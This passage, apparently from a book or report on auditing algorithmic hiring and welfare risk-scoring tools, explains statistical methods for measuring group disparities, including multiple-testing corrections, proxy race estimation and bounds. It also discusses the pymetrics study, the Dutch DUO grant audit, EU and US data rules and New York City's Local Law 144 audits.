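A regulator that tests 20 positions with no real disparities has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This prevents most false alarms but makes the tests miss many real disparities.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions flagged, usually to 5%. It uses p-values, which are the probabilities that chance would produce gaps at least as large as those observed. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th of $m$ values with

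$$0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flags that position and every one before it.

Say an auditor tests ten positions. Six have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor flags six. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, only the first four values fall below their limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the auditor flags four. Under Bonferroni, the auditor flags two.

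Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor estimating how common disparities are across a vendor's clients needs the correction. An employer that checks its only vacancy has run a single test, and it makes little sense to excuse its result because the vendor has hundreds of other clients. A regulator that searches hundreds of positions and pursues the worst one has picked a result that chance may have exaggerated, and should confirm it on new applications.

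### How pooling can hide or create a disparity

The next table shows a hypothetical vendor with two clients.

| Position | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.40 |
| Finance | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, the warehouse job against group A and the finance job against group B, with $z$ about 5.8 in each. The pooled figures show equal selection rates, but a group B applicant for the finance job is still at a disadvantage.

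Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants from both groups for one job and 20% from both for another. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply for the first job and 800 of group B's 1,000 apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%. The vendor's ratio is 0.54, although the two groups have the same selection rate within each job. An auditor who only has pooled data can't tell whether pooling makes the tool look better or worse than it is.

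### The pymetrics study

pymetrics is a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 count as recommended.

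Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made through the platform between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto or edit the findings.

The pooled selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so the platform as a whole passed the four-fifths rule. With this many applications, $z$ is roughly 40, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

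The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.80 and $z$ was at least 1.96, and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The last two rows of the table use the corrected results.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic/Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
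| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The correction matters most for Hispanic applicants, for whom the number of positions with adverse impact falls from 46 to 6. For Black applicants it falls from 136 to 82. If the models had treated everyone alike, 772 tests would have produced about 19 significant gaps in this direction by chance. That number could be somewhat higher because the comparison is always with the highest-scoring group, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the 136 found for Black applicants.

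The 82 positions failed by a wide margin. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have led to a recommendation. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications for these positions, so the average gap was about 29 percentage points.

Positions with adverse impact were also unusually large, with about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with roughly 200 for all the positions tested. One likely reason is that the test has less statistical power in small positions. For example, if a position has 25 white and five Black applicants and the model recommends 15 of the white applicants, it would have to reject all five Black applicants before the gap became significant. Some of the small positions that passed may therefore have disparities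 as large as those in positions that failed.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid much of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which is a pass, but 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction and eight still did after it.

The researchers explain the difference between the pooled and separate results with an example like the warehouse and finance jobs above. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Bana says this is roughly the pattern they found. Complete reversals appear to be less common in the published figures than the example implies, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after correction. Much of the difference probably arose because pooling averaged severe disparities in a minority of positions with many milder ones.

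Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and Black men sent 35.4% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because splitting by sex adds groups that could have the highest rate and leaves out people who did not report their sex.

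### Applications and applicants

Several accounts of the study confuse its figure for applications with its figure for applicants. The researchers found that 25.87% of *applications* from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives this as 26% of Black *applicants*, as does Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026) also refers to applicants, though the article gives the figure correctly.

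30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact. This is higher than the share of their applications that went to such positions, because one such application is enough for a person to count. Someone who applied for four jobs, one of which had adverse impact, counts as one affected applicant, but only one of their four applications counts as affected.

Neither percentage is the share of people who lost a recommendation because of a disparity, since both include many applicants who were recommended and others who would have been turned down anyway. The 11,513 additional recommendations, or 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants, come closer to measuring the loss.

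### Why earlier audits found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier examined 60 jobs at 26 employers, with about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about a tenth of the jobs would have been below 0.80, so individual jobs can fail even when the average looks reassuring.

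An outside team had also audited pymetrics in 2020. As Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the auditors reviewed the code and documentation for seven completed models but had the accompanying data for only one. They confirmed that the software tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release, and they failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings.

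The findings of that audit and the 2026 study can both be correct. The test before release used a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who apply for a particular job may differ from the bias group in ways that affect their scores. For example, a bank might attract mostly cautious applicants from one racial group and a broader mix from another. If the bank's model gives cautious people higher scores, the racial groups could have similar selection rates in the test but very different ones among the bank's applicants.

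Wilson and colleagues raised this possibility, but took some reassurance from the company's promise to retest models on real applicants every year and replace any that failed. Their audit did not cover those annual tests or intersecting groups. pymetrics (2023) acknowledged in a white paper that the applicant pool can strongly affect results, and said it checked deployed models frequently. The position-level findings suggest that these checks did not prevent large disparities in dozens of positions.

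Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg and the Financial Times (*AI tools lead to 'clear racial disparities' in job hiring*) asked for comment on the study. According to Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, an outside firm audits the assessment annually under New York City's hiring-tool law. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's guidance appears to allow the same kind of pooling.

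### Limits of the pymetrics data

Race is missing for 59.8% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count unidentified applicants or test positions with too few identified ones. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently from those who don't.

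The researchers also applied a US standard to applicants around the world, and London was the most common city in the data. Bana notes in Smith's interview that earlier research included overseas positions that US employment law may not cover, but the same caution applies to the new figures. Some employers also sorted applicants into three or five tiers, so their recruiters may not have treated a score of 0.5 as the cutoff.

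The study had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so the data can't show whether a model's recommendations were justified or whether a fairer model would have worked equally well.

### Following one person across many employers

Even a complete set of position-level ratios doesn't show what happens to someone who applies repeatedly. pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, and Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used. Someone who applies again may therefore have less chance of a different result than they expect.

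Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which is only about 20 people. The researchers also observed more universal rejections than predicted by their own baseline, which uses the actual rejection rates of the positions people chose.

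They then ran the game results of 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every position. But when the researchers limited each person to positions related to those they had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

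For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They found that universal rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. The experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which limits the comparison as evidence that shared algorithms cause universal rejections. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate may be rejected everywhere by employers that share no software.

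### Choosing the level in advance

The hypothetical employer's specification doesn't say whether to calculate a separate ratio for each post. Its population is "everyone who applies for an advertised post", so the 0.69 may combine results from several jobs. The employer should have settled this before anyone saw the data. Otherwise the vendor can hide a disparity by pooling results, and a claimant's lawyer can keep dividing them until one appears.

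A hiring audit should usually group results mainly by position, with one version of the model and one threshold in each group. Applicants in the same group compete with each other under the same rule, and the employer can change that rule if it fails. US guidelines also assess adverse impact job by job, but these practical reasons would hold even if the government withdrew the guidelines. The auditor can add results for each model across all its positions. If a model fails in every position, the model itself is the likely cause, but if it fails in only one, the auditor should look first at who applied there.

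The cost of this choice is small samples. Extending the audit period helps, as long as the model stays the same. The auditor can also combine evidence across positions without simply adding up the applicants, using the Mantel–Haenszel test:

$$z = \frac{\sum_j (E_j - O_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j V_j}}, \qquad V_j = \frac{n_{Aj}\, n_{Bj}\, m_j\,(N_j - m_j)}{N_j^2\,(N_j - 1)}$$

For each position $j$, $O_j$ is the number of people recommended from group B, and $E_j$ is the number expected if both groups had the position's overall selection rate. $V_j$ measures how much $O_j$ would vary by chance. It depends on the numbers of applicants from each group ($n_{Aj}$ and $n_{Bj}$), their total ($N_j$) and the number recommended ($m_j$).

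Suppose ten positions each have the small employer's results, with 45 of 100 people recommended from group A and 6 of 20 from group B. The expected number of recommendations for group B in each position, $E_j$, is 8.5, so the group is 2.5 short. No single position comes close to significance, but together the ten give a $z$ of 3.9. The test compares the groups within each position, so it would also correctly find no disparity if group B's overall rate were lower only because its members applied for positions that are harder to get.

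The warehouse and finance disparities would still cancel out in the combined test, so it can't replace the separate ratios. The employer's specification could require a ratio and interval for every post, an individual significance test for posts with at least 114 applicants from the smaller group, and one Mantel–Haenszel test across the rest. The 114 comes from the power calculation for a true ratio of 0.69 with five times as many applicants in the larger group. An agency worried about smaller disparities, or with a different mix of applicants, would need to recalculate this minimum.

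## Measuring disparities when group membership is not recorded

All the ratios so far depend on knowing whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B. The hypothetical employer asks applicants this on a monitoring form. Many organisations don't ask, and the law stops some from asking, so an auditor may have a complete log of decisions but no way to compare groups. The auditor can then ask people directly, guess their group from other data, get a statistics office to link the records, or work out every result that the missing data would allow.

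### Asking people

Self-report is the usual first choice, because people know their own background better than an observer does. US employers once identified employees' race for federal workforce reports mainly by looking at them. The EEOC (2026) says it switched to self-report in late 2005.

Self-report is weak because people can decline to answer, as with the 59.8% of pymetrics applicants whose race is missing. Suppose 60 of group B's 200 applicants leave the question blank, perhaps because they fear the answer will count against them, and the tool recommends six of them. It recommends 56 of the 140 who answer, or 40%. Without the blank forms, the impact ratio is 0.89 instead of 0.69, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. Collecting more forms with the same pattern of blanks would not correct the error, but would make the result look more precise.

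The employer's metric specification offers some protection because it requires a count and a selection rate for people who state no group. If that rate were 10%, an auditor could see that these people are selected at a different rate from everyone else, but not which group they belong to.

### Guessing from names and addresses

When a person's group is not recorded, an analyst can estimate it from other data (a proxy estimate). In the United States, the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). According to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), Meta used a BISG-based method to reduce racial bias in advertising as part of its settlement with the US government.

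BISG combines two census figures:

$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{surname} \mid \text{group}) \times P(\text{group} \mid \text{area})$$

For example, an applicant might have a surname shared by 6 in every 1,000 members of group B and 1 in every 1,000 members of group A, and live in an area that is 20% group B and 80% group A.

1. For group B, multiply 0.006 by 0.20 to get 0.0012.
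2. For group A, multiply 0.001 by 0.80 to get 0.0008.
3. Divide each result by their sum, 0.0020. The applicant has a 60% chance of belonging to group B and a 40% chance of belonging to group A.

In an area where half the people belong to group B, the same surname would give 86%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which describes LinkedIn's use of BISG, includes a real case in which a person called Diaz in one ZIP code has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white.

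The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are unrelated within each group. This condition fails if, for example, people of Chinese and Indian descent live in different neighbourhoods but share one "Asian" category. The census figures are also incomplete. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names.

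### Why correct probabilities can give the wrong disparity

Even perfect probabilities can produce a badly wrong impact ratio. Suppose surname and area divide the hypothetical employer's 1,200 applicants into two sets.

| | Chance of belonging to group B | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Everyone recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 50% | 45 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 76 of 200 |
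| Second set | 10% | 405 of 900 | 31 of 100 | 436 of 1,000 |

The analyst sees only the probabilities and the last column. The usual approach is to count each person as a partial member of both groups, so somebody in the first set is half a member of group B. Group B's estimated selection rate is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 76 + 0.1 \times 436}{0.5 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 40.8\%$$

The same calculation gives 43.0% for group A. The estimated impact ratio is 0.95, although the true ratio is 0.69.

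The method assumes that two people with the same surname and area have the same chance of a recommendation, whatever their group. In the example they don't. The size of the error follows from the definitions:

$$\text{true rate} - \text{estimated rate} = \frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(B, Y \mid \text{surname, area})]}{P(B)}$$

Here $B$ is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and $Y$ is 1 for people the tool recommends. The numerator is the average covariance between $B$ and $Y$ among people with the same proxy values. If the tool recommends group B's members less often than their neighbours with the same surname, the numerator is negative and the estimate of group B's rate is too high. If it recommends them more often, the estimate is too low and the method can exaggerate the disparity.

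*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that BISG's errors often correlate with the outcome and generally make disparities look smaller than they are. An auditor who gets a ratio of 0.95 from BISG therefore shouldn't treat it as a pass.

Even when guesses of group membership are highly accurate, their errors can distort the measured disparity, especially if one group is small. In the income data experiment described earlier, guesses of gender from names were correct 94.2% of the time. If the employer sorted its applicants into A and B with that accuracy, and the mistakes were random, 58 members of the large group would be among the about 246 people labelled B. The measured impact ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.77.

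*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* proposes a correction that compares people with different surnames in the same area. Suppose group B makes up 80% of the people with one surname and 20% of those with another, and the tool recommends 33.8% of the first set and 42.2% of the second. Between the first surname and the second, group B's share falls by 60 points and the selection rate rises by 8.4 points. A complete change of group would therefore change the selection rate by 8.4/0.6, or 14 points, which is the true gap.

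In a test on North Carolina voter records, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. It relies on the assumption that surnames do not affect the outcome once race, area and other recorded characteristics are accounted for. This is plausible for party registration but harder to defend for hiring, because a tool or recruiter reading CVs may react to the name itself.

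### Bounds that assume nothing

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the full range of disparities that fit the observed data. Statisticians call this partial identification.

Suppose 240 of the employer's 1,200 applicants leave the monitoring form blank. Among those who answer, the tool recommends 360 of 800 from group A and 50 of 160 from group B, a ratio of 0.69. It also recommends 102 of the 240 people who left the form blank. The lowest possible ratio comes from assuming that those 102 all belong to group A and the other 138 to group B:

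$$\frac{50/298}{462/902} = 0.33$$

The opposite assumption gives a ratio of 1.51. With a fifth of the group labels missing, the data are consistent with the tool recommending group B anywhere from a third as often as group A to about 1.5 times as often. Researchers have computed such bounds for New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools.

Extra information narrows the range, and the auditor can add it one piece at a time:

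| What the auditor assumes | Possible impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the blanks | 0.33 to 1.51 |
| 40 of the 240 blanks belong to group B | 0.54 to 1.07 |
| Also, group B's blanks have a selection rate within 10 points of group B's known rate | 0.65 to 0.74 |

Only the last range shows whether the ratio is below 0.80, and it depends on an assumption that the vendor could dispute. Reporting the ranges is still better than reporting a single number, because everyone can see which assumption decides the result. The ranges account only for uncertainty from missing answers, so an auditor who wants to generalise beyond these applicants would need to widen them to allow for chance variation.

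Similar bounds work when the group is missing for everybody and the auditor has only proxies. In a set of $n$ people with $n_B$ from group B and $r$ recommendations, the number of group B members recommended must lie between

$$\max(0,\; n_B + r - n) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(n_B,\; r)$$

For the two sets in the BISG example, the limits are 0 to 76 and 0 to 100. Group B's selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 88%, a range too wide to be useful. If surnames and areas had separated the groups almost completely, with 190 of group B's members in a set of 200 people and ten in the other set, the same method would give a ratio between about 0.58 and 0.83. The auditor could then say that the tool recommends group B less often, but not whether it fails the four-fifths rule. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that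 this kind of range can also be calculated for differences in error rates.

### The audits of DUO's checks on student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave extra money to students who lived away from their parents. To find students who only claimed to have moved out, it used a formula that scored each student from 0 to 180. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address scored higher. DUO staff then reviewed the scored students and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit. The formula did not use ethnicity, and DUO did not record it.

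In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers had defended them against DUO's accusations had a migration background. The figure was alarming, but it covered only students with lawyers, and the journalists gave no figure for students DUO had not accused. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to investigate. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (February 2024) could not measure bias by origin because the data were not yet available.

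The consultancy PwC, working for the education ministry, used a proxy instead. The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that PwC had looked at the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood.

Statistics Netherlands then linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It gave the auditors totals for groups of students but did not disclose any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals, which cover more than 300,000 grant recipients across several years. The most representative year was 2014, when university students still qualified for the grant.

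| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background | Chance compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Checked | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |

The formula doubled the chance of a high-risk rating for students with a non-European background, mainly through type of education and distance from parents. Age reduced the disparity, because these students were older on average. Staff choices then added to it. Among students with a high-risk rating, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to face a check as those of Dutch origin, so an audit of the formula alone would have missed most of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and pointed to possible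 causes in the working instructions, such as the exclusion of student houses from visits.

The minister told parliament that the distortion seemed stronger than PwC's work had suggested. One would expect PwC's neighbourhood proxy to understate the distortion, because it treats everyone on a street alike. But the education ministry's internal note *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024) cautions that the two methods can't be compared one-to-one.

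Linked data can mislead when some people have no score. The formula could not score students whose parents' address was unknown, which was common among students born outside Europe. This is why the 2019 ratio for high-risk ratings was 0.9, an apparent slight advantage for students with a non-European background. Among students who did get a score, about 48% of those with a non-European background were rated high risk, against 34% of all others, by the report's counts. DUO's staff also checked students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin that year.

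The addendum is also inconsistent about how many students DUO selected in 2014. It gives the total as 2,810, but its breakdown by risk category adds up to 3,180. The smaller figure equals the number of visits with a recorded finding, so DUO probably selected the other 370 students but did not complete visits to them.

Statistics Netherlands also rounded every count to the nearest ten to protect privacy. This hardly matters for 42,800 students, but it does for small groups. In 2019, DUO selected 40 unscored students, 30 of whom had a non-European background. Because both counts are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. The data also count students whose grandparents migrated as Dutch, so they can't show how DUO treated this group.

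The audit could not establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. They made up 86.3% of the 1,240 students found to have misused it, which Algorithm Audit attributes largely to excessive checks. These checks explain the high number, but not why roughly 60% of visits to these students ended in a finding of misuse, compared with 17% for everyone else. The difference could reflect real behaviour, the addresses staff chose to visit or the way inspectors judged what they saw. Random checks could have separated these explanations, but DUO's two random samples, of 387 and 293 students, contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, too few to do so.

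In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could have found the disparity without data on students' origin. Their tool sorts students into clusters with very different rates of high-risk ratings. The formula rated 50% of students high risk in one cluster, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Official statistics then showed that an estimated 41% of students in the highest-rated cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

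The result is less impressive than it looks because the tool clustered students by the same three characteristics that the formula used, so it was bound to find clusters with different scores. The connection with origin came from the official statistics. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, which seems right.

DUO's case also shows when aggregate data are enough. The formula gives essentially the same score to everyone with the same education, age band and distance, so anyone who knows the share of each origin in each combination can calculate the disparity in scores almost exactly. Aggregate data are not enough to measure disparity in the staff's choices. DUO selected 2,400 students from the high-risk group, and without linked records, anywhere from none to all of them could have had a non-European background.

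The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and later announced a €61 million compensation plan.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a European employer can compare men and women far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

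Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

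Lawmakers argued over how broad the exception should be. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked for it to stay limited to strictly necessary cases, as the National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement restored that standard. An organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
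- It limits reuse and protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions make a public audit harder. An outside auditor may count as another party. The employer could then calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity but could not rely on Article 4a to show the auditor the records behind it. Once the employer deletes the data, nobody can recompute the ratio. Agencies will probably need their own legal power to see the data, or an arrangement like the Dutch one, in which a statistics office links the records.

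For most of the newly covered organisations, Article 4a is also only a permission and explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. It might not have helped DUO, because it applies to AI systems and models, and Algorithm Audit found that DUO's formula involved no AI. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The US proposal and the case against collecting

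The United States may soon have less data of this kind. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports known as EEO-1 to EEO-6. Under the best known, EEO-1, private employers with at least 100 employees must report each year how many people they employ by race, sex and type of job. Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) notes that the vote alone did not change employers' obligations. The public could comment on the proposal until 24 August.

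The EEOC argues that the reports may push employers to discriminate to make their numbers look better. It also argues that requiring every large employer to classify people by race may violate the Constitution. It would still request records when it investigates a complaint.

Losing EEO-1 data would have little direct effect on auditors of hiring tools, because the data counts employees, not applicants, and so can't be used to calculate a selection rate. DirectEmployers (2026) notes that the separate duty to keep demographic records under the Uniform Guidelines would remain, although the government is considering withdrawing those guidelines too. The larger loss would be a way to notice that the makeup of an employer's workforce looks unusual before anyone complains.

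Privacy advocates have a different objection, which doesn't depend on US constitutional law. A file that lists applicants by ethnicity, religion or disability can leak, and a later manager or government can use it for something else. Proxy estimates carry the same risks, and they also attach a possibly wrong guess to people who may have refused to answer.

Nobody can correct a disparity they can't see, and DUO is strong evidence for this. Its criteria had been public since 2012, yet Algorithm Audit found no record of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers warning the agency about bias in the following years. DUO itself checked in 2019 whether the formula discriminated directly, found that it did not, and apparently never considered indirect discrimination. Waiting for complaints would have been a poor substitute for measuring the disparity, because a student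 who received a visit couldn't know how often other students did.

Linkage addresses much of the privacy objection, since neither DUO nor its auditors saw an individual student's origin. It requires a trusted statistics office with good population records, and groups large enough for rounded figures to remain useful. A private employer with 20 applicants from group B has neither, and would do better with a voluntary form that it stores separately from the applications and does not share with recruiters or the tool.

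## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law is a good test of how one written metric works when many auditors apply it to many tools.

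The metric is the impact ratio, as defined in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

### The required calculation

If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, for a total of 23 ratios. The comparison group is always the one with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1.

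The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants to several employers. The tool selects 48% of the men and 47% of the women, a ratio of 0.98. Only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.80, the ratio of 0.79 for Native American women. The tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American women, compared with 215 of the 412 white men. Selecting one more of these women would raise their ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then explain the omission and give the group's size and selection rate. Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.80, although a reader could still calculate that ratio from the published selection rates.

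The example also contains a mistake. One table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the figures in the table that splits them by sex add up to 172 of 395. Both tables can't be right, because the first has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the first table and 0.84 using the second.

Many vendors supply only a score and let each employer decide how high is high enough. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

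$$\text{scoring rate} = \frac{\text{group members who score above the median of all applicants}}{\text{all members of the group}}$$

The city's second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of the seven racial and ethnic groups have ratios below 0.80, as do ten of the 14 combinations. The lowest ratio, 0.33, is for Asian women. The employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool, because the law has no pass mark and, according to DCWP, does not require any specific action in response to audit results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles discrimination complaints.

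### Faults in the metric

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

They consider the median unrealistic as a cut-off because employers set their own thresholds. In the earlier example, where men score 60 on average and women 57, the median is 58.5 if there are equal numbers of men and women. About 56% of the men and 44% of the women score above it, so the published ratio is 0.79 whatever threshold the employer uses. The actual ratio is 0.90 for an employer that accepts everyone above 50 and 0.54 for one that accepts only those above 75.

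The scoring rate can also be unusable if many people get the same score. If 60 out of 100 applicants receive the top score, the median is the top score and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, so the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

The formula assumes that being selected is the preferred outcome. It was not for two tools in the collection, both from HackerRank, whose software includes a plagiarism detector. If a plagiarism detector flags 10% of one group and 20% of another, the second group has the higher "selection rate" and gets a perfect ratio of 1, while the first gets 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues left these two tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

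Auditors also disagreed about which group to compare the others with. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the comparison group has the highest rate, as the definition requires. Nearly all of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which had assessed tools from the vendor HireVue for four employers. Because of how DCI combined data, the comparison group sometimes didn't have the highest rate. The 54% figure therefore reflects one auditor's method more than the practice of auditors in general. Another audit apparently ignored groups under 2% when choosing the comparison group.

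The choice of comparison group can change whether a tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 60%, the largest group has 50% and a third group has 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor compares it with the very small group, but 0.84 if the comparison is with the largest.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, reports that nearly all the audits it covers had ratios above 0.8. Both findings can be true because the second describes individual ratios, 96% of which were above that line in the paper's 13 distinct reports, and an audit can contain 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.80, 61% of audits of that size would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios probably reflect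 small groups and chance, so the 53% doesn't measure the share of tools that discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

An obvious amendment would be to add a pass mark. It would work better if a tool failed only when a ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant, as suggested earlier. With the 0.80 threshold alone, the tool in the city's first example would fail because of one Native American woman, although the gap is well within what chance could produce ($z$ is 0.89).

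Several smaller amendments would repair the formula itself:

- Auditors would report ratios at the thresholds employers actually use. Gerchick and colleagues go further and want measures of disparity across the whole range of scores.
- The rule would say which outcome counts as favourable, and whether a very small group can be the comparison group.
- A minimum number of people would replace the 2% exclusion. At present, an auditor with a million applications could omit a group of 19,000, while the auditor of the 168 "culture fit" scores has to publish a ratio for four Pacific Islander men.

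Gerchick and colleagues also want audits to cover disability, pregnancy and age. That would fill a real gap, but it would also create more small groups and missing data.

### Faults in the data rules

An auditor may pool records from every employer that uses a tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum for how much of the data must come from that employer, and DCWP confirms that the pooled employers can have used the tool for different types of jobs.

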